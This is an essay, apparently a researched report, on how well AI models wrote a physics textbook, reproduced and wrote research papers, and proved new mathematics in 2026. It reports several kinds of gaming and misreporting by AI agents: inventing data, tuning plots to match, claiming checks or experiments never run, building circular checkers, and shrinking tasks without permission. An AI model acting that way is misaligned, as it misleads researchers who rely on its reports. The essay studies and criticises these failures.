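Whether repeated edits improve the book depends largely on how the script decides which changes to keep. Suppose GPT-5.5 moves the more intuitive explanation to the front of a chapter because beginners will like it, then later moves the more rigorous one to the front because it is more precise. Each change looks like an improvement, but the chapter could end up back where it started. A script that kept a change only when the chapter's score rose on a fixed scale could not repeat this cycle, although it could still get stuck in one of Renfro's hollows. The scale would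 also have to measure clarity. The checks on Yin's project page cover layout, broken files and algebra. His planning files contain further writing standards, but these help only if the model can tell which of two explanations meets them better.

Marko proposed that an expert take monthly copies of a chapter and judge whether it was getting better. The test would be more convincing if several specialists compared an early and a late version without knowing which was which. If the text was changing without improving, they should prefer the later version about half the time. The software that stores Yin's files keeps earlier versions, so anyone with a copy of the public history could still make this comparison for the weeks before the freeze.

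### Coverage, correctness, selection and teaching value

A sound textbook has to do several things, and Yin's manuscript does some of them much better than others.

| Part of the test | What it requires | Yin's manuscript in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The main topics of the subject | Largely met, judging by the contents list |
| Correctness | True statements and working equations | Not shown, with errors in passages Moore read |
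| Selection | One consistent approach, without material the reader doesn't need | Not met, in Woit's view |
| Teaching value | Students who can use the subject afterwards | Not measured, though Woit expected almost none |

Coverage is the easiest to overestimate, because a contents list shows only what an author meant to include. A better measure would be to take topics from the syllabuses of several university courses and check whether the book has a definition, an explanation and a worked example for each. The section on modular tensor categories would fail the check for a definition.

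Specialists could measure correctness by checking passages chosen at random. If they found serious errors in 10 out of 100 passages, the true rate for the whole book would probably be between 5% and 18%. They should also check passages from an established textbook without knowing the source, since human authors make mistakes too.

How well a model selects material is harder to score, and Yin's project gave GPT-5.5 little reason to leave anything out. A page limit would make the model's choices visible. Michael Hutchings suggested in a comment on Woit's post that a model might do better if asked for about 50 pages on one topic, written for a particular reader. The model would have to omit what that reader doesn't need, and experts could then say what they would cut or add.

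To measure how well the AI's book teaches quantum field theory, a university could randomly assign students who had finished a course in quantum mechanics to read either its chapters or the same topics in a standard textbook. Both groups would study for the same amount of time, solve problems written by someone who had seen neither book, and take another test a few weeks later. The study would need roughly 64 students in each group to reliably detect a moderate difference. Few universities have that many people starting quantum field theory in one year, so several would have to take part. An introductory mechanics book would be much easier to test, and closer to what most people mean by a physics textbook.

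Asking the students how much they had learned would not be enough, because the whole textbook would cover material new to them, and readers are least able to notice mistakes in unfamiliar subjects. In the discussion under Woit's *HEP-TH and AI* (2026), an anonymous participant found ChatGPT's explanations shallow on familiar subjects but apparently knowledgeable on unfamiliar ones.

A third group of students should learn by asking a model questions, because physicists in the same discussion were much more positive about that. Chethan Krishnan said that AI had made it far easier to enter subfields he didn't know. Three months after dismissing the textbook, Woit found a model very helpful with confusing points in a subject he was studying. Students can tell a tutor when they are lost, so a model might be a good tutor for years before it could write a good book.

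### GPT-5.5 and its successors

The simplest defence of the textbook test is that the model Yin used was soon out of date. Moshe, a physicist in the same discussion, expected any assessment of what AI could do in physics to change within weeks.

Later results support him on calculation. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected problems that contributors had solved but never published. Each would take a leading physicist about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that leading models solved about 60% in preliminary results that September. GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90% of the finished set. A model that good at calculation should make fewer mistakes like the missing c/24.

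But every problem in Raju's set came with a question and a checkable answer, while a textbook writer has to decide which questions are worth asking. There is less evidence that newer models have improved at choosing what to explain or at explaining it well. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit discusses a manuscript that the physicist Nathaniel Craig wrote with Astra. Woit could easily tell their sections apart. Astra had produced large amounts of rigorous argument, while Craig's sections read like an ordinary good physics paper. A commenter on another of Woit's posts, *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, argued that even correct AI-written work could deserve the word "slop" if nobody had made it readable.

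Yin would probably mind this less than Woit does. He told Harvard's student newspaper in April that he would be happy for AI to find an answer as long as there was a way to verify it. According to 量子位, 25 mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal warned in September that AI was producing answers faster than people could understand them and pass them on. Yin endorsed a reply by the mathematician Timothy Nguyen, who argued that a verified proof can support further research even before any one person fully understands it. That may be true of a proof, but a textbook is useful only if people can understand it.

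The manuscript's faults may also come as much from the script as from GPT-5.5. If Marko described it correctly, each run was asked only to suggest one more improvement, which encourages small additions to the existing text. The same model might have written a better book if it had planned 400 pages in advance and been free to delete whole chapters. Someone could test this by giving GPT-5.5 and Astra that assignment with the same harness, then asking the same physicists to read both books without knowing which model wrote which.

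## Can a model write a correct paper from an abstract?

Razied's paper test is harder when the abstract reveals less. One abstract might end, "We find that the material stops superconducting at 41 kelvin." Another might end, "We calculate the temperature at which the material stops superconducting," so the model would have to work out the number as well as how to calculate it.

Knowing the result helps an honest researcher. If her calculation gives 55 kelvin instead of 41, she knows to look for a mistake. But it also makes it easy for a model to cheat by adjusting its program until the answer is 41. Someone who read the honest paper and the rigged one without running the code might not be able to tell which was which. A better test would include some abstracts with altered results, because a model that had done the calculation would report that the number was wrong, while one that worked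 backwards would still write a convincing paper.

"Correct" is also hard to define. Different methods can lead to the same result, so a model might write a sound paper that has little in common with the original. And if the original is public, the model may have read it during training.

Most researchers have tested versions of this task that give the model more or less than an abstract. At one extreme the model gets the whole paper, and at the other it chooses its own topic.

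### Starting from the paper itself

In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to reproduce the numerical results by writing the code from scratch. Research groups at Peking University had chosen the papers and reproduced the results themselves, which showed that the tasks were possible. A grading agent then compared each attempt with the research groups' version. The score was 60% for matching the data, 30% for correct code, 5% for understanding the method and 5% for handing in everything required.

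The best agent in March 2026, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 34%. It scored 78% for understanding the method but only 21% for the data. No agent completed a reproduction, which required scoring more than 90% on all four measures.

The agents usually chose the right method but made mistakes carrying it out. One left out a factor of i, the square root of −1, and its program returned "not a number" for every entry in a table. In a calculation of nuclear structure, the forces on the particles should have depended on the particles themselves, but the agent used fixed forces because that was simpler. The total binding energies were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the experts allowed an error of half a million.

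Some agents invented data. In one quantum simulation, an agent wrote what looked like a complete program, but the figures came from a smooth curve whose constants the agent had typed in. Several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. The instructions had forbidden inventing data, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that agents lose track of early instructions during long jobs.

These models were from early 2026, so the zero is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which both came out that September.

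The experiment closest to Razied's test is *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026), which reduced 51 recent papers from AI conferences to overviews averaging 463 words, roughly twice the length of a typical abstract. Agents had to write each paper from its overview, the original figures, tables, references and section headings, and the code if it was available. The tables already contained the results, so this was mainly a test of writing.

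Miyai and colleagues scored the presentation from 1 to 5. They also counted major claims that contradicted the original paper, such as a wrong number or a wrong description of the method.

| Agent | Presentation | Major false claims per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 3.26 | 10.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 12.0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 |

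Sonnet 4.6's papers were better presented than GPT-5.4's but contained more than three times as many false claims. The researchers hand-checked 97 of the claims that the grading had flagged as false and found that 96% were false. They did not look for false claims that the grading had missed, so the true numbers may be higher.

For 12 of the papers, Miyai and colleagues also tried a longer overview of about 1,500 words. Sonnet 4.6's false claims fell from 9.8 per paper to 2.3, presumably because it had fewer gaps to fill. An abstract leaves larger gaps than either overview, and a model can fill them only by doing the research or by making something up.

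### Schwartz's one prompt and 110 drafts

In December 2025, Schwartz tried giving models only the question. When electrons collide with their antiparticles, positrons, they produce a spray of particles whose shape physicists describe with a number called the C-parameter. Theory predicts how often each value should occur, but the standard approximations give meaningless results at a kink in the curve called the Sudakov shoulder. Schwartz wanted a paper that corrected the prediction there.

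In a two-sentence prompt, he named the problem and the level of accuracy he wanted, and asked for a derivation of the main formula, a comparison with earlier results, a check against simulations and a final plot. He gave the prompt to all the leading models, and they all failed badly.

He then supervised Claude Opus 4.5 on the same problem, as he would a second-year graduate student. He chose a project that he was confident he could do himself. Under his rules, he could give Claude only written instructions and could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each proposed a plan, and he had them merge the best ideas into a list of 102 tasks. Claude kept a separate file of notes on each task so that it could look up earlier results.

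Even at this point the model needed supervision, because it reported that it was ready for the second stage after finishing only seven of the fourteen tasks in the first. By the end of the third day it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, but Schwartz found problems when reading it closely.

Claude adjusted parameters to make its plots match instead of looking for errors. Schwartz asked for a plot with a band showing the uncertainty from three sources. Claude decided that one source made the band too wide and left it out, then altered the curve to make it smoother. When he asked it to verify formulas, it sometimes invented terms that were not in the paper, or reported that it had checked something it had not.

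The most serious mistake was at the beginning, where Claude copied a formula from a different physical system without changing it. The formula splits the calculation into simpler parts, and every later result depended on it. It looked so natural that Schwartz missed the mistake at first. He spent hours confirming that the formula was the problem, then told Claude in two sentences what to do about it. Claude derived the missing part correctly and redid the calculations.

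Claude also did not identify which checks to make. Schwartz had to suggest the standard ones, and each exposed more mistakes. Claude took about five minutes on a check, while a student who did not know it might have taken two weeks. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini review Claude's calculations. The models caught many of each other's mistakes, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not, but all three missed the same terms in a few places.

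The work took two weeks and 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. The paper contains a new theorem of a kind he says is uncommon in his field, and other physicists are already using it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published his account, although it criticizes Claude's honesty.

This was a remarkable result for a 2025 model, but Claude did not pass the paper test. Claude did all the calculations, but Schwartz had to notice when they were wrong. Someone without his knowledge would have ended up with the draft from the third day and a set of convincing plots. Repeating his prompt with a newer model would not be a clean test, because the paper has been public since January 2026.

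Schwartz's Harvard colleague Andy Strominger and several other physicists divided the work differently in a paper they wrote with OpenAI in early 2026 on gluons, the particles that carry the force between quarks. According to OpenAI, the physicists chose the question and worked out the simplest cases by hand. GPT-5.2 then simplified their answers, found a pattern and proposed a general formula, which an internal version of the model proved. Schwartz understands that the model did this one hard calculation largely by itself. He still thinks that people had to point it in the right direction, because models cannot yet recognise an interesting problem.

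### Fifty calculations without a supervisor

By autumn 2026, the best models rarely needed help with individual calculations. Suvrat Raju's collection of unpublished physics problems came out in full that October. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave all 50 problems to five agents without hints. The answers are hard to guess, so a high score is unlikely to be luck.

Contributors often adapted a problem from one of their own recent papers. One such paper, for example, was about a kind of stretched-out black hole in five dimensions, and the new problem was to find a related result in four. Chandra and colleagues think that before AI agents, only a few other experts could have adapted the equations and solved them on a computer, and that it would have taken several days.

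GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web, for about $2.30 each, and 46 when it could not. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Several of Astra's answers were first counted as wrong, until the contributors found mistakes in their own solutions. That may explain the earlier figure of nearly 90% for Astra. Each agent attempted each problem only once, so small differences between the scores mean little.

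Web access had only a small effect, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the research literature. The problems were new, but most of the methods were in papers in the models' training data. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve the problems they contributed, so the answers may not have been entirely secret.

On the black hole problem, the weaker models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 found the right earlier paper but used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. Claude made a very similar mistake in Schwartz's project.

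### Papers that nobody has written yet

A research paper involves many such calculations, and the researcher also has to decide which ones to do. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to suggest follow-ups to 15 of their papers. One suggestion was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm could tolerate before its answer became wrong. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published a study of any of these questions.

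Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups. Each agent received the earlier paper with its code and data, and a full list of the conditions its own paper had to meet. Agents could use the internet and had no time limit. The researchers restarted them up to five times if their work was unfinished. A valid submission had to be honest, include everything required and meet the scientist's standard for success. None of the 135 submissions was valid.

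Of the submissions, 114 failed the honesty check. In 90 the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had never done. Many had more than one of these faults.

The rule was strict: a submission failed if it missed a single item in any of the three groups. Nearly all of them lacked some required file or record that a journal might not insist on, such as a dated plan. Lee and colleagues also report a more lenient count that allows a submission to miss a tenth of the items in each group. By that count, 13 of Astra's 15 submissions were honest, eight were complete and four met the scientist's standard.

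It is also unclear how often a person would have succeeded, because some of the scientists asked for a better version of an existing method, and there may not be one. But an impossible task would not excuse an agent for reporting experiments it had not run. Even under the strict rule, honesty varied widely between models. Astra passed the honesty check on 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed it. Astra also judged all the papers, including its own, which makes its lead less certain.

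### Fifty-six research projects

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), released in November, is the largest test of whether agents can work from a question alone. It contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists made from their own research projects, which had taken an average of about 270 days. An agent gets instructions like those a supervisor might give at the start of a project, with data or software where necessary. It has ten hours to search the literature, choose a method, do the research and submit its numerical results with a manuscript.

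To pass, an agent must first get the numbers right. A program compares them with reference values that the agent can't see, and they have to pass every test. A second AI agent then reviews the manuscript, the code and the record of how the first agent worked, using criteria that the physicist wrote. Some of these criteria are "blockers", which the physicist considers essential for the work to be scientifically valid, and an attempt that misses even one of them fails.

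The remaining criteria measure quality. The reviewer scores each one as 0, 1 or 2, and the physicist gives it a weight from 1 to 10. An attempt that passes every test and blocker gets the score

$$S=100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

where s is the score for a criterion and w is its weight. Suppose there are three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a manuscript scores 2, 1 and 0 on them. It gets 13 of a possible 20 points, so S is 65. A manuscript with one wrong number gets zero, however well the agent wrote it.

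You et al. tested 22 models and gave each three attempts at every task. The table shows six of them at their highest settings.

| Model | Passed every numerical test | Also passed every blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10.7% | 3.6% |

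Opus 5.5 passed 46 of its 168 attempts and passed 25 of the 56 tasks at least once. The margins of error for Opus 5.5 and Astra overlap, so either might be the better model. In 31 attempts, Opus 5.5 got all the numbers right but failed a blocker. Gemini 4 Argon failed a blocker in almost three quarters of its numerically correct attempts.

These figures depend partly on the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol. In an earlier round, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37 of Opus 5.5's attempts, while Opus 5.5 passed 44 when it reviewed the same attempts.

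The physicists also investigated why agents failed. Each task's contributor read three attempts by Astra, at its second-highest setting, and explained what had gone wrong. Other physicists then checked the explanations. Astra was originally marked as failing 143 of 168 attempts, but the physicists found that nine of these should have passed. In one case, the software that read the manuscript had lost a minus sign. Correcting these grading errors raises Astra's pass rate from 15% to 20%.

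The most common fault was a lack of rigour, which the physicists found in 48% of the failures. Poor physical intuition contributed to 34%, and problems with the literature to 27%. Wrong physics was less common than any of these. An attempt could have several faults.

In one task, Astra had to measure a slight regularity in how galaxies are spaced. Its programs reported a precise spacing even for data with no such regularity, and Astra had not tested them well enough to notice. In a task about soldering circuit boards, it overlooked the risk that too much solder would cause a short circuit. You et al. think Astra often has the relevant knowledge but lacks the experience to see that it matters.

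In the 33 tasks where the physicists could supply their own paper, those papers scored an average of 96% on the manuscript criteria. People can therefore meet the criteria, but the physicists wrote those criteria with their own papers in mind. Grading another physicist from the same field would be more informative, because they might have good reasons to choose different references or a different approximation.

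### Machine-learning papers

Agents can do most machine-learning research entirely on a computer, so some developers have let them choose the topic as well. In August 2024, Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers submitted three papers written by a second version of the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received scores high enough for acceptance.

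That was a milestone for automated research, but workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and two of the three papers didn't meet even the workshop's standards. Schwartz finds the successes of such systems "a bit forced", because people run hundreds or thousands of trials and then call the best one interesting. A system that chooses its own topic can also avoid whatever it does badly.

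Review scores are an unreliable measure of correctness. Miyai and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers with worse fabrications. Human reviewers are more reliable, but few rerun the experiments. Lee and colleagues mention a study in which coding agents produced invented or invalid results on about 80% of the tasks they attempted. A reviewer who saw only the finished papers could easily have missed many of these results.

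In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, then asked the researchers who had written those papers to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. A further attempt at one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

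Two papers is a very small sample, and researchers may judge an approach harshly because it differs from their own. Lee and colleagues also point out that the authors did not set their criteria before seeing the work. Still, these authors had spent months on the same question and knew better than a conference reviewer would which shortcuts would invalidate the answer.

### Good at calculations, bad at papers

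These tests measure such different things that giving a model more help does not always lead to a better result.

| What the agent receives | Test | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole paper | Qiu and colleagues | Over 90% on all four measures | No complete reproduction |
| An overview, figures, tables and code | Miyai and colleagues | No pass mark | 3.0 major false claims per paper |
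| An earlier paper, its code and a new direction | Lee and colleagues | Every condition met | 0 of 135 |
| A research goal | You and colleagues | Every numerical test and blocker passed | 46 of 168 |
| One precise question | Chandra and colleagues | The right answer | 49 of 50 |

Strict marking explains some of the gap between calculations and papers, because an agent that only has to give one right answer has far fewer ways to fail than one that must also satisfy a reviewer on every essential point. But Opus 5.5 solved 92% of the separate calculations and got all the numbers right in only 46% of its attempts at whole projects, so something else must be going wrong before anyone reads the manuscript.

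Small errors also add up over a long project. If an agent got each of the 102 tasks in Schwartz's plan right 98% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all of them right only 13% of the time. A researcher who made mistakes just as often but corrected nine out of ten would finish without an error 82% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, and some do no harm, but the example shows how much checking matters.

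The agents are bad at checking their work. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that the agent had been too lenient on its own work in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left out four when it wrote the program to run them. It then built a checker from that program's list, so the checker reported that all 41 listed experiments were complete. Fable 5 kept relying on the checker in later reviews.

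You et al. call the same problem circular self-verification. If an agent's check relies on the assumption that caused the mistake, the check will pass. Schwartz ran into this when Claude could not find the error in its main formula. Qiu et al. add that wrong scientific code often runs without an error message. An agent that sees a plausible number instead of a crash has no reason to look for a bug.

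Agents also stick with a failing approach too long or give up on the goal too early. In 34 of the 64 submissions, the agent noticed that it had not met a requirement and wrote the paper anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method missed its target and did worse than the old one on all three additional materials it tested. It reported this honestly, but it had no deadline and could have tried something else. In 21 submissions, the agent made the task smaller without permission, for example by running fewer experiments.

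Chandra and colleagues say that a good researcher who is stuck on a hard problem will find a simpler one that is just as interesting, and that agents are bad at this. When the agents studied by Lee and colleagues made a task smaller, they often left out the part the scientist cared about. The two complaints are compatible, because simplifying a question well requires knowing which part can be left out.

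Chandra and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to taste. When they asked agents for new research problems, the agents concentrated on details that a person would find dull. They acknowledge that this is an impression they have not measured. Schwartz also points to taste. He thinks models produce plenty of ideas but cannot predict which will lead anywhere.

Poor taste in problems may explain why agents have not made a major discovery in theoretical physics by themselves, but it explains much less about these failures, because the scientists who worked with Lee and colleagues, You and colleagues, and Kirgis and colleagues had already chosen the questions. The agents lacked something closer to the judgment that made Schwartz distrust a plot because it looked too good.

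An agent can have another model check its work, as Schwartz did, though his three models sometimes missed the same errors. Newer models also seem to need less help. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7% of the physics projects, and GPT-6 Astra, released later the same year, passed 23%. For now, though, someone who gives Opus 5.5 a research goal will get an acceptable paper about one time in four, and will usually need a physicist to tell whether the paper is acceptable.

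## New mathematics, and whether it shows generality

In 2026, models began to produce new mathematics faster than mathematicians could read it, though they have not yet made a major breakthrough in physics by themselves.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs a benchmark called FrontierMath. The problems in its hardest tier, Tier 4, are close to research level, but each has a definite answer that a program can check. When Epoch released the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, 量子位 reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and had then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

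The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 had 43 problems instead of 50. The errors may have unfairly lowered some early models' scores, but they are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

Every answer on Tier 4 was already known to somebody, and a model can get full marks without proving anything. FrontierMath also has a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models have solved only two of these within the fixed budget, partly because a problem stays open only if everyone who has tried it has failed. Models might solve more with a larger budget, since developers have used far more computation than that on single problems.

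OpenAI announced one such success in May 2026, when a model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points, lines and shapes. That August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed that most of the models' successes had been counterexamples (quoted in Gamburd, 2026, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*). He credited the models' wide knowledge and their ability to explore many paths that a person would consider unpromising. A counterexample is usually easier to check than a long proof, because mathematicians can confirm that it disproves the conjecture without knowing how the model found it.

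### What a Lean proof guarantees

For long proofs, mathematicians increasingly rely on Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. An author writes the definitions and the theorem as code, then the proof as a series of steps. A small program at the core of Lean checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something it has already checked. An author can skip a step with the keyword "sorry" or add an axiom that assumes what they want to prove, so readers need to check for both. If the code contains neither and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem in the code almost certainly follows from the standard axioms.

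But that theorem may not be the one its author had in mind. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the answer never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The formula a − b + b = a is therefore false in Lean for some natural numbers, although true in ordinary arithmetic. Someone who copied a formula from a paper without noticing this could prove a different claim. To rule that out, an expert has to read the definitions and the theorem, but not the proof.

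A written proof can also be wrong even when Lean accepts its supposed translation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the expression x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a proof of this fact that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. Astra's version used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

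Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it in every case. Their result covers all possible mathematical texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing one paper with its code.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, a point where the velocity becomes infinite after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

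On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that it could. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours, and Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. If the result holds up, it is by a significant margin the most important proof an AI has found, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

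Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the singularity as a vortex that spirals towards a central point and stretches along its axis while a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's wording allows such a force, so the proof meets two of the institute's alternative statements of the problem. It doesn't by itself settle whether a singularity can form without an external force.

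The agents built on much human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years constructing singularities by hand in simpler equations for an ideal fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took their approach further with help from Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough in mid-August. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying it began its own effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but he says it did not answer the question about training. If the drafts did reach the model, the proof is weaker evidence that it can find a strategy on its own.

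Lean verified the proof, which persuaded most mathematicians that the theorem was true. Understanding the proof was harder, because the written version is 166 pages long and the code is 616,000 lines. Gamburd, writing shortly after the announcement, knew of nobody who had read the whole paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the proof could help the field after serious rewriting but so far "doesn't teach us much". By contrast, Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's proof to Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, in half an hour by phone.

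The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and warned that its process for judging prizes was deliberately unhurried.

In October, Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code contain different proofs. One step in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding step in the code needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. The functions have derivatives of every order, so needing one more may not affect the theorem. The paper and the code also give different formulas, with different arguments, for a bound involving the fluid's pressure.

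Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two different proofs. Lean has checked only the proof in the code, so the theorem is better supported than the paper's proof.

### Seven hundred manuscripts, then Yang–Mills

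On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results in geometry, algebra, logic and other fields. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of work with ChatGPT Pro. An OpenAI representative said the company had released about half of the results without full verification.

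OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error that ruined its argument, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. A faithful Lean translation would have exposed the sign error. The three withdrawals are only a minimum count of the serious mistakes, because many of the results had not been fully checked.

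Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). One expert's view of 30 papers can't establish the quality of the whole collection, but it illustrates how little we learn from counting manuscripts, because a correct theorem may still not interest people who work on the subject.

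OpenAI announced three further results on 26 October. The first was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how little space a thin needle can sweep out as it turns. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how quickly any algorithm can solve a certain problem. OpenAI released the model's output for both, and experts began working out what the results mean.

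The third claim was about Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind physicists' account of forces between particles. Part of another Millennium problem is to show that the theory exists, meaning it makes rigorous mathematical sense without approximations. OpenAI asked five physicists to examine the proof before releasing it, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the claim in about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They wrote that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

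Peter Woit, who had criticised the AI-written textbook, disputes in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's proof meets the existence part of the problem. Under the official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, a proof of what they call weak existence doesn't count unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. Roughly, a proof of weak existence takes finer and finer approximations and shows that some of them approach a limit, but reveals little about that limit. Woit says this is the kind of proof OpenAI has, while the physicists, Jaffe among them, judged that the model had met the existence part. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", which could be true even if the proof doesn't meet the terms he helped to write. Nobody has yet solved the other part of the problem, which asks for a proof that the theory contains no massless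 particles.

The committee released the written proof later in November. OpenAI had also claimed to have constructed a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass in the Standard Model. Lean can't resolve that dispute, because it checks whether a construction is consistent with its definitions, not whether it should be called a completion of the Standard Model.

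### Erdős problem 1196

An earlier and much shorter proof is better evidence of what a model can contribute, because mathematicians have read, understood and used it.

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {4, 6, 12} isn't. Erdős gave each number n above 1 a weight of 1/(n log n), where log is the natural logarithm, and proved in 1935 that the total weight of a primitive set can't exceed a fixed limit. In 1966 he and two colleagues suspected that the limit for primitive sets whose members are all larger than some number x approaches 1 as x grows.

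Jared Lichtman had spent four years proving a related conjecture of Erdős, and had also worked on this one for many years. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro proved it in a run without human help. Lichtman, Tao and several colleagues then developed the method in a paper.

The method uses an old tool, the von Mangoldt function Λ. If q is a power of a prime p, then Λ(q) is log p, and otherwise it is zero. The values for all the divisors of a number n add up to log n. For example, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 of 12 contribute log 2, log 3 and log 2, which add up to log 12.

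This allows a random walk that moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. From 12, the walk goes to 6 with a probability of 28%, to 4 with 44% and to 3 with 28%. The walk could also run upwards, but the downward version is easier to follow. People contributed the downward version while proving another theorem in the paper. Each number the walk reaches divides all the numbers before it, so the walk can land on at most one member of a primitive set.

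Suppose that many walks come down from very large numbers, and that they pass through each number n at a rate equal to its weight, 1/(n log n). The rate at which they arrive at n from its multiples is

$$\sum_{q\geq 2}\frac{1}{nq\log(nq)}\cdot\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log(nq)}\approx\frac{1}{n\log n}$$

The first fraction is the rate at which walks pass through the multiple nq, and the second is the chance that a walk there steps down to n. For large n, the sum is almost exactly the rate assigned to n, so the rates are consistent. The total rate at which walks cross from above x to below it is then about 1. Each walk lands on the primitive set at most once before crossing. The weight of the set is the total rate of those landings, so it can't be much more than 1.

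Lichtman explained that people had missed this because, since 1935, everyone had begun by turning the problem from analysis into probability in a particular way. That step seemed so natural that nobody looked hard at the alternative. He compared the proof to a chess opening that players had neglected out of habit and taste. He thought it might be the first AI proof worthy of "The Book", in which Erdős imagined God kept the most elegant proof of every theorem, but he reportedly still preferred to call it clever rather than original.

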